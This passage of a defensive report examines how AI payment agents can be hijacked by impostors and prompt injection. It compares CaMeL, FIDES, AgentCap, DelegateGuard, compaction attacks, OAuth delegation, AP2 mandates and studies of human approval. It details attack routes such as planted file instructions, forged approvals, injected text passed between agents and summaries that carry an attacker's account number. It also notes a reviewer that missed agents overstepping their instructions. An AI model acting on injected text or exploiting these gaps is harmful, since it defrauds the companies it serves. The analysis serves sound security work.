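Separating the two models stopped nearly every attack even without the policies. In about two-thirds of the pairings of user task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not, so the program never called it. An exception occurred when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool specified in the file, so the file's contents again controlled what the agent did.

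The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped only a handful of further attacks, but an accounts-payable agent is unusually exposed to attacks of that kind. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay as a text file instructs, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. A clerk who tells an agent to pay whatever the invoices say is giving it the same kind of task. According to Garby and colleagues, the file attack succeeded in the original CaMeL tests, and CaMeL's designers placed it outside their threat model.

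Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, shows the same trade-off. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both failures involved this replaced file. Randori's planning model can endorse a source in advance, which means treating the source's contents as trusted for a stated use. Without endorsement, Randori resisted the replaced-file attack but could not do legitimate tasks of the same kind, and its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

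CaMeL also costs more to run, because providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. That expense is small for an agent that pays $9,000 invoices, and the lost tasks are a more serious drawback.

The guarantee also depends on labels following the data everywhere. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, if a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, the result counts as trusted. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of orders, which is closer to a forged note of approval. These attacks succeeded 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL's normal mode, because values lost their labels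 when the quarantined model extracted them. A strict mode, which also tracks influence through the program's branches, stopped them all. Developers can repair these faults in the code, but CaMeL has no proof that no others remain. Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in a new programming language to get such a proof, which a computer has checked.

### FIDES and the cost of reading

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the text itself, which CaMeL's planning model can never do. Once the model reads the text, FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential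 actions such as payments.

With GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 of the attacks in AgentDojo. FIDES carried out 21 with policy checks off and none with them on, after Costa and colleagues removed trials that AgentDojo misjudged. They used one fixed style of attack. The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

| GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
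| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The first row shows the agent with standing permission. FIDES recovers some of the tasks that an ordinary agent loses when the checks are applied, except in travel. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the lost banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which the policy deliberately blocks, so a better model would not recover them.

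The perfect score against attacks is also weaker evidence of payment safety than it seems, because the policies in these tests checked whether outside text had influenced the decision to use a tool, but not whether the values in the call came from a trusted source. Under such a policy, an agent could take an account number from an invoice without opening the variable that holds it, and pay that account. The distributor would need the stricter policy that Costa and colleagues describe, which also requires the values to be trusted.

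FIDES has an optional feature that would be risky for approvals. The isolated model can restrict its answer to yes or no, and the policy may then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted text. This is reasonable for checking whether an email asks for a meeting, because a yes or no is too short to contain an attacker's instructions. But if the question is whether the finance chief has approved a bill, an attacker needs only a forged note that makes the model answer yes. Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

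### A token for each action

In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), an agent has no standing right to use its tools. Each call it proposes goes to a policy engine, which issues a signed token if the call passes its checks. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before the call runs. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a limit on uses. It also lists capabilities the agent must already have and others that it may not combine with the one granted. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

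The policy engine checks the payee before issuing the token, which does not itself include the payee. The check passes if the payee is named in the user's request or in a trusted record, and fails if the payee appears only in untrusted content. An account number found only in the impostor's invoice would therefore fail. But if the system accepted the impostor as the user, the account number would be in the user's request, and the engine would issue the token.

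An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of uses, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, the new token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The second agent can't do anything new, use the right more often or keep it longer. But the resource has to stay the same, so the first agent can't narrow a right to make transfers so that it covers only one supplier, as it could by adding a caveat to a macaroon.

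AgentCap gave up much less useful work than CaMeL or FIDES. The table covers 949 attacked trials in AgentDojo.

| Model and permissions | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standing permission | 45.6% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o, AgentCap | 5.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, standing permission | 33.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentCap | 0.0% | 75.0% |

Without attacks, AgentCap completed 3.1 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 7.2 points fewer when both used GPT-5.4. With GPT-4o, Progent stopped attacks about as well as AgentCap but completed only 59.6 percent of tasks under attack, because its rules often excluded values the agent turned out to need.

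The loss is small because AgentCap lets the model read everything and protects only the values that the policy's author thought to list. This should worry a buyer, because some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o changed an unlisted value or used a data field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies from the descriptions of the user tasks in the test. They finalized the policies before running any trials, but a company won't have a list of future tasks to write its policy from.

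Another of their tests shows that expiry dates and usage limits alone aren't enough. When a model proposed three malicious calls, standing permission allowed all three, while AgentCap allowed none. A token that limited only time and number of uses let eight calls through before it ran out. AgentCap also rejected nine attempts to widen a delegated right or reuse it in another session. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

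One safety feature could cause trouble. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default, and multiplies it by 0.7 after a refused call. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money. One refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and each normal action then closes only 1 percent of the gap to 1. The agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anybody:

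1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.80.

An outsider who occasionally provoked a refusal could keep the distributor from paying its bills. The distributor could avoid this with a lower threshold or faster recovery. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers, memory that lasts between sessions, and delegation between organisations to later work.

In DelegateGuard, a trusted adapter turns a user's task into a first capability, which agents can narrow further with each delegation. A grant records its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations and destinations, how many further delegations are allowed, and whether it has been revoked. When an agent delegates, it can narrow any of these except the holder, but it cannot add anything. Grants in the prototype have no expiry time.

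Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, none of which involved payments. In 45 attacked conversations with a small open model, confidential data leaked 38 times with unrestricted permissions and 9 times with DelegateGuard, which blocked no legitimate work. All nine leaks went into code-review comments, which the agent was allowed to write and outsiders could read. In their other tests, a plain list of permitted destinations stopped leaks about as well. However, the list blocked none of the ten actions in which an agent continued a cancelled task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while DelegateGuard blocked them all.

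Those results depended on a correct initial grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grant for convenience, and 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. When they instead left out a necessary operation, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard also can't control traffic that bypasses it.

### Outside text that comes back as the user's

These designs all need software that knows which words came from the user. Two common features of agent systems can erase that knowledge.

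Delegation in ordinary language can undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the main one to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the main agent both correctly kept this text in variables. The main agent then put the summary into a written request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. A mail-sorting agent at the distributor could pass on an impostor's instruction in the same way by describing the message to a payment agent.

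Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, but the Slack example shows that an attacker who knows about it can still exploit it.

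The other feature is compaction. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. A system like Progent would then write the agent's permissions from the summary instead of the user's request.

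Their test of what happens to a limit the user has set runs as follows:

1. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, gives a different account number as plain information.
3. The software compacts the conversation. The summary contains both numbers.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Permissions written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 percent). When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the permissions, the rate was 59 percent. Permissions written from the user's own words never allowed this payment. Fei and colleagues then let an agent act under the permissions from the summary, and the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 trials.

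The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting planted orders. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, two recent models flagged the attacker's details as suspect in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. They seldom flagged an account number that someone had simply stated. Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p(genuine) be the chance that a system working from text alone allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p(forged) the chance for a forged one. Then

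p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D,

where D measures how far the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. An impostor who copies a supplier's usual notice exactly brings D to 0. The theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in which an agent can't tell a true approval from a false one, covers that extreme case, and this version also covers imperfect forgeries.

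Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write new permissions for every request, whereas Progent's own integrations write them once per session. Later summaries can't affect permissions fixed at the start, but those permissions suit only the first task. In two-task sessions, the agent completed the second task 7 times out of 60 with fixed permissions and 41 times out of 60 with permissions written for each request. CaMeL resisted attacks better after compaction, and the attacker succeeded in 3 of 36 banking trials.

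The proposed remedy gives the agent the summary but derives its permissions only from the user's original messages. The software attaches a keyed digest to each message when it arrives. After compaction, it releases the complete list of messages in order, or releases nothing if any message is missing or altered. In 40 attacked trials, no attacker's action went through while the agent worked from the summary. But the digest proves only that a message arrived through the user's channel. If the system has accepted an impostor as the user, the impostor's order also gets a valid digest and is kept after compaction.

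### How to count the lost work

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual measure of usefulness because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would stop for a person's approval before each consequential action. They therefore counted how often each agent needed approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24 percent of AgentDojo tasks without having to ask. FIDES, which asked only when an action failed its policy, completed 50 percent without asking. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model knows the policies and takes them into account when planning, completed 59 percent.

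This is a strong argument for a company that already has someone approving each payment. But the distributor's agent pays up to $250,000 without asking for approval, so protection would add interruptions, and the harsher comparison is the right one.

None of these studies compares CaMeL, FIDES, AgentCap and DelegateGuard on the same tasks with the same model. Even the AgentDojo scores come from different versions, one with 629 attacked trials and another with 949. According to Fei and colleagues, *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapted its attacks to CaMeL and other defences, found that defences outside the model held up best. There are no measurements, with either standing permission or capabilities, of what happens when the system mistakes an impostor for the user. The result can only be inferred from each design's rules, which let the impostor order whatever the real user could have ordered.

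### Genuine approvals that arrive by email

If outside text can't cause a payment, the real finance chief can't approve one by email either. This is a fair objection to CaMeL and FIDES, and the lost banking tasks show that it matters. A company that wants to keep emailed approvals has a few options, each with a different weakness.

The planning model could write a program that pays supplier 212 only if an email says the finance chief agrees. CaMeL's normal mode would allow this because it doesn't track influence through conditions. A forged email could then trigger the payment but not redirect it, since the program takes the account from the company's list. Normal mode would therefore stop the new-account payment but allow the goods payment. Strict mode would refuse the payment whether the approval was forged or real.

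The software could also label emails according to their sender. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the distributor could mark messages from the finance chief's address as trusted. Like any address check, this would miss an impostor using the finance chief's real mailbox. It would also mark a fraudulent invoice as trusted if the real finance chief forwarded it, unless the software labelled the forwarded part separately.

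When a Prudentia agent needs to act on an untrusted email, it can ask the user to endorse the email, and the software then treats the contents as trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email with ten jobs in it needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19 versus 37) and completed almost as many tasks. These figures assume that people never make a mistake. A clerk who endorses a convincing email from an impostor approves everything in it, including an account number that might have looked wrong on a payment screen.

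An accounts-payable agent would be safer if the clerk approved the payee and amount of each payment instead of endorsing the email requesting it. The clerk can still learn from the finance chief's email that a bill is urgent. The distributor loses only the convenience of letting that email authorize the payment.

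## Evidence on signed delegation and human approval

CaMeL, AgentCap and similar designs assume the user is genuine, so the distributor needs another way to verify that an order comes from the finance chief. It can check where the message came from, require the finance chief to sign the order, or have a person confirm it.

### What a verified sender address proves

Mail servers check senders' domains with three standards. Under SPF, a company publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the company's mail server adds a digital signature to each message, and receiving servers check it against a key that the company publishes. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the "From" address that the reader sees, and it lets the company ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails.

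A message that passes came through a server that the domain's owner had authorized. The check stops an impostor who puts the distributor's real domain in the "From" line but sends from an unauthorized server. An impostor who owns a lookalike domain can still pass by setting up all three standards correctly, so software also has to compare full addresses.

All of these checks fail when the impostor has taken over the finance chief's real mailbox. The distributor's own server signs any message sent from a logged-in account, so domain checks can confirm that the message came from the company's mail system but not who wrote it.

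### Signing the order itself

The finance chief can instead sign each order on a personal device. The keyed digest in a macaroon relies on one secret key, so whoever can check the code can also create it. A digital signature uses two keys. The private key stays on the signer's device, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. A signed order for a payment could work as follows:

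1. The agent drafts an order that states the account, the amount and the invoice.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, displays these details on the finance chief's device.
3. The finance chief approves with a fingerprint or PIN. The device signs a single document containing the action, the account, the amount, the name of the agent that may use the order, an order number and an expiry time.
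4. The agent passes the signed document to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the signature against the finance chief's public key, compares every detail with the proposed payment, and confirms that the order has not expired and that nobody has used it before.

If anyone changes a digit of the account number after step 3, the check fails. An impostor who controls only the mailbox can't complete step 3.

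A single signature has to cover both the permission and the request. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed them as separate documents, which allowed an attacker to attach a different request to valid permissions. The fix was to sign both together. European rules for online payments contain a similar requirement, called dynamic linking. According to AP2's *Glossary*, it ensures that the payer explicitly consents to details such as the amount and the payee.

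### What token exchange records

Many companies already use OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another on somebody's behalf by presenting a token. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, can record that an agent is acting for a specific person. The agent sends an authorization server two tokens, one for the finance chief and one for itself. If the server's policy permits the combination, it issues a new token for the payment system. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the finance chief, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. If that agent delegates to another, the next token can list the second agent as the current actor, with the first nested inside the same field.

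The distributor's payment log would then show the finance chief's name as well as the agent's. But the standard also permits tokens that omit the actor. It treats earlier actors in the chain as informational only, so the receiving system must not use them to decide whether to allow access.

More importantly, the token doesn't prove that the finance chief asked for a particular payment. The authorization server may have relied on a login from that morning, and a token that permits "payments" covers the $48,000 transfer as well as the $9,000 one. If an impostor's email deceives an agent that already holds the finance chief's token, the log will record the impostor's order under the finance chief's name. A later OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify a payee and an amount, but this helps only if the finance chief sees and approves them.

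### Which requirements current systems meet

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) list eight requirements for a system in which agents delegate to other agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, so a safeguard counts only if it works whatever the model outputs. The table shows their ratings for three developer frameworks, token exchange, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

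| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person at every step | No | Partly | Yes |
| Delegation can only narrow a right | No | No | Partly |
| A stolen token is useless to anyone else | No | Partly | No |
| Tokens expire quickly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly | No |
| Revocation promptly reaches the point of use | No | Partly | No |
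| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | No | Partly |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly | No |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and its tools carried out unauthorized calls. They judged CrewAI and AutoGen by reading the code that runs the tools, and MCP and token exchange by reading the specifications. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit. The MCP ratings are less certain because a second table in Dantuluri and Sundi's paper gives MCP no credit for changing keys or revocation and partial credit for logging, the reverse of the ratings above.

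Live MCP servers can fall well short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 servers, in which more than 40 percent offered tools without authentication. The survey also found at least one OAuth flaw in each of the 119 servers tested for them.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation and checks it before every call. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked agent could reach an average of 1.5, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The researchers have not yet tested the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

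The paper reports that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, which is true when the attack needs an action outside the scope of the agent's token. The broker can't block misuse within that scope, so it would allow the goods payment to a listed supplier. Its guarantee also depends on correctly identifying the person. In one test, an attacker who could present another agent's identity successfully used that agent's stolen token, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this dependence.

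### Standards that are still drafts

The American standards agency NIST has not yet issued guidance on how companies should identify agents. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper in February 2026. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes a demonstration project as planned. In November 2026 the centre's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project "potential" and was inviting comments. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.)

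The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has more detailed proposals. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Each agent gets its own identity and short-lived credentials, and when it acts for a user, the system keeps the user's details for authorization decisions and audit records. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and a record of delegation across several agents.

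Both documents are working drafts from July 2026, and the one by Kasselman and colleagues expires in January 2027 unless updated. That draft also leaves out the step that matters most for spoofed executive authority, translating an instruction in ordinary language into the permissions an agent should request. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) makes the same complaint about the web's new identity systems for agents, which show who is asking but not whether to comply.

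### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, took it on as a starting point for a common standard, along with a proposal from Mastercard. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

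1. The shopping agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs the final version.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers how much the user will pay and by what means. Both contain a digest of the merchant's signed order, so neither works with a different order.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows the mandates to the user and obtains a signature.
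4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order.

A trusted company that provides the agent may sign instead of the user, in which case the merchant relies on that company to have obtained the user's consent.

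When the user is absent, the agent works from "open" mandates the user signed earlier. These set limits, such as a budget, and name the key the agent must use. The agent signs the final mandates itself, and the recipients check them against the limits. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the agent to finish its task.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection and that designers must therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signed limits are meant to cap the loss when an agent goes wrong. But to prevent an agent from spending the same open mandate twice, AP2 instructs the agent itself not to sign overlapping purchases, which fits poorly with treating it as a potential attacker. The payment companies may reject the duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require them to, so a company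 that used AP2 should insist on it.

AP2 doesn't yet suit most of the distributor's payments. According to its overview, the first version supports methods such as credit and debit cards, while real-time bank transfers are listed as future work.

### What *Whispers of Wealth* attacked

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested how far AP2's signatures protect a user whose agent reads hostile text. They built a shopping system on AP2 version 0.1, with four agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials per condition.

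In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description. The attack counted as a success if the shopping agent ranked that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials with the instruction and in none without it. In six of those ten, the product clearly conflicted with the user's request.

In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to get the agents to reveal another customer's stored details. The attack exposed sensitive data in two trials, and in three more the system began to retrieve data but didn't fully expose it. In one failure, the agent accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again. Quarkslab's medical assistant made much the same mistake. A signature on the payment mandate can't prevent this, because the data leaks before anyone signs a payment.

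Debi and colleagues measured rankings and data leaks, not completed payments. In the version they tested, the user had to approve the cart and the payment, and some users would have noticed the wrong shoes. Ten trials with one model and one shopping task are too few to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The experiment does show that an attacker can influence what the user is asked to sign without breaking any signature.

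Version 0.2 added defences against the reuse of old mandates, but the problem with rankings remains. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the new version and rated eight as high risk in at least one configuration. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They concluded that a valid mandate doesn't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

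A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved certain details, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the key's owner was holding the device, that the screen displayed the details correctly, or that the stated reason for the payment was true.

### How often people catch a bad request

A signed approval offers little protection if the signer doesn't pay attention to the request, and people who see many requests pay little attention to each. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are safe. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because plans are rarer and easier to judge, or simply because they prefer a different approach.

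Anthropic also ran an experiment to distinguish inattentive approvals from approvals of safe requests. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

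Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, since it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so a finance chief about to send $48,000 would probably be more careful. The drop during the session is more relevant to the distributor, because someone who approves invoices all afternoon faces the same repetition.

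An automatic reviewer may not recognise a false order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The reviewer judges consent from the user's messages, so if the system accepted an impostor as the user, the impostor's order would count as consent.

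Some people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do, with some reports falling into both groups. Bucci and colleagues recommend matching the amount of checking to the consequences of the action, because people who face constant requests tend to grant broad permission to make the requests stop.

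### What an approver needs to see

Many approval prompts show only a single command or a question about whether to allow an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that without context, the user has to guess. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's decisions improve when they see more information. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The tasks covered email and calendars, documents, and procurement.

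| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

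The last screen contained only facts already in the log. It placed the user's original instruction above the exact action, summarised the combined effect of the earlier steps in one statement, and linked that statement to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, as the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

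Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. When the problem was visible in the action itself, as it would be with a transfer to a prohibited recipient, they approved 7 of 40 requests with the best screen and 10 of 40 with the log. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, who may have known less than accounts staff would. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which probably made them more alert than a clerk who sees one fraud in several hundred invoices.

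Given these rates, the distributor probably shouldn't rely on a clerk reading a plain prompt. In the earlier calculation, a call-back reduced the expected annual loss from new-account payments to about $7,400. If the only check were approval by a clerk who did no better than the volunteers with the short description, the loss would be about $40,700. With the best screen, it would be about $17,900.

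To catch a false payee, the approver needs information about the account as well as the supplier's name. For a bank-detail change, the screen should show the old and new account numbers side by side, the date of the last payment to the old one, and where the new number came from. A useful statement of the consequence would be "This number came from an email received on Tuesday, and the company has never paid it." For the goods payment, the approver needs the purchase order, the delivery address and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

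This information has to come from the company's own records. If the agent writes a summary for the approver, an impostor who has deceived the agent also influences the summary. Hossain and colleagues took the details from a separate recorder that did not rely on the agent's account of its own work. They also recommend checking the action again if any value changes after approval. A signature over those values would do this automatically.

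### Confirming with the apparent or the real requester

An agent that asks for confirmation can get it from the impostor, as happened with ServiceNow's agent. If an agent replies to the finance chief's hijacked mailbox, the impostor answers. Confirmation from the apparent requester therefore adds no evidence about who sent the order.

Out-of-band verification reaches the real requester, for example through a device that the finance chief registered earlier. The confirmation must also repeat the account number and the amount, because a finance chief who is asked only "Did you send me an invoice today?" may truthfully say yes while thinking of a different invoice.

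*iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal to attach a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a specific machine-readable action. This could stop a hijacked agent from approving its own request. Proof of human approval alone would not stop someone impersonating the finance chief, because the impostor is also a person, so the provider would also have to match the approver to the enrolled finance chief.

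### The three requests with two signatures

Suppose the distributor's payment system acts only on orders that the finance chief has signed and a second approver has countersigned on a separate device. The second approver calls suppliers on known numbers to confirm new bank details and checks deliveries against the warehouse's records. The table shows what happens if the impostor has access only to the mailbox, has stolen and unlocked the finance chief's signing device, or has tricked the real finance chief into signing.

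| Request | Impostor has the mailbox | Impostor has the signing device | Finance chief is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-account payment | Stopped: no signature | Stopped if the second approver reaches the real finance chief | Stopped only if the second approver checks the reason for the payment |
| Bank-detail change | Stopped: no signature | Stopped by the call to the supplier | Stopped by the call to the supplier |
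| Goods payment | Stopped: no signature | Stopped if the approver finds that no goods arrived | Stopped if the approver finds that no goods arrived |

The signature stops an impostor who controls only the executive's mailbox, a large improvement over the shared-rights rule and any check on the email itself.

A thief with the unlocked device can produce valid signatures for all three requests. Short expiry times don't help, because the thief can sign new orders. The distributor can cancel the device's key once somebody reports the theft, but until then only the second approver can stop the thief's requests. If the signing device is also the finance chief's phone, a call to the usual number may reach the thief. The second approver would then need another way to confirm the request, such as speaking to the finance chief in person.

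If the finance chief is deceived, as Fideuram's chairman was, the second approver has to check the claim behind the order, for example by finding the contract. The payment to a new account is the hardest to check because the distributor has never dealt with the payee and has no known number to call. The approver must find contact details independently and ask what the payment is for.

The impostor may also write to the second approver in the finance chief's name and explain why the payment is urgent. An approver who accepts that explanation relies on the same false claim as the agent. The payment system could help by hiding the agent's account of the request until the approver has looked at the company's own records.

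An impostor can also exploit the process for replacing a lost device. If the distributor registers a new device based only on an email, an impostor who controls the finance chief's mailbox can register their own and sign orders with it. Meta's recovery assistant had a similar weakness. The distributor should register signing devices in person, or require two other managers to approve a replacement.

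Requiring two signatures on every invoice would soon cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured. The finance chief could instead sign one order a week that lists the suppliers, their account numbers and a total, and sign separately for any new or changed account. But the weekly order would cover the goods payment, so nobody would look at it individually. To stop it, software would have to compare each bill with the purchase order and the delivery record, and send a person only the bills that don't match.
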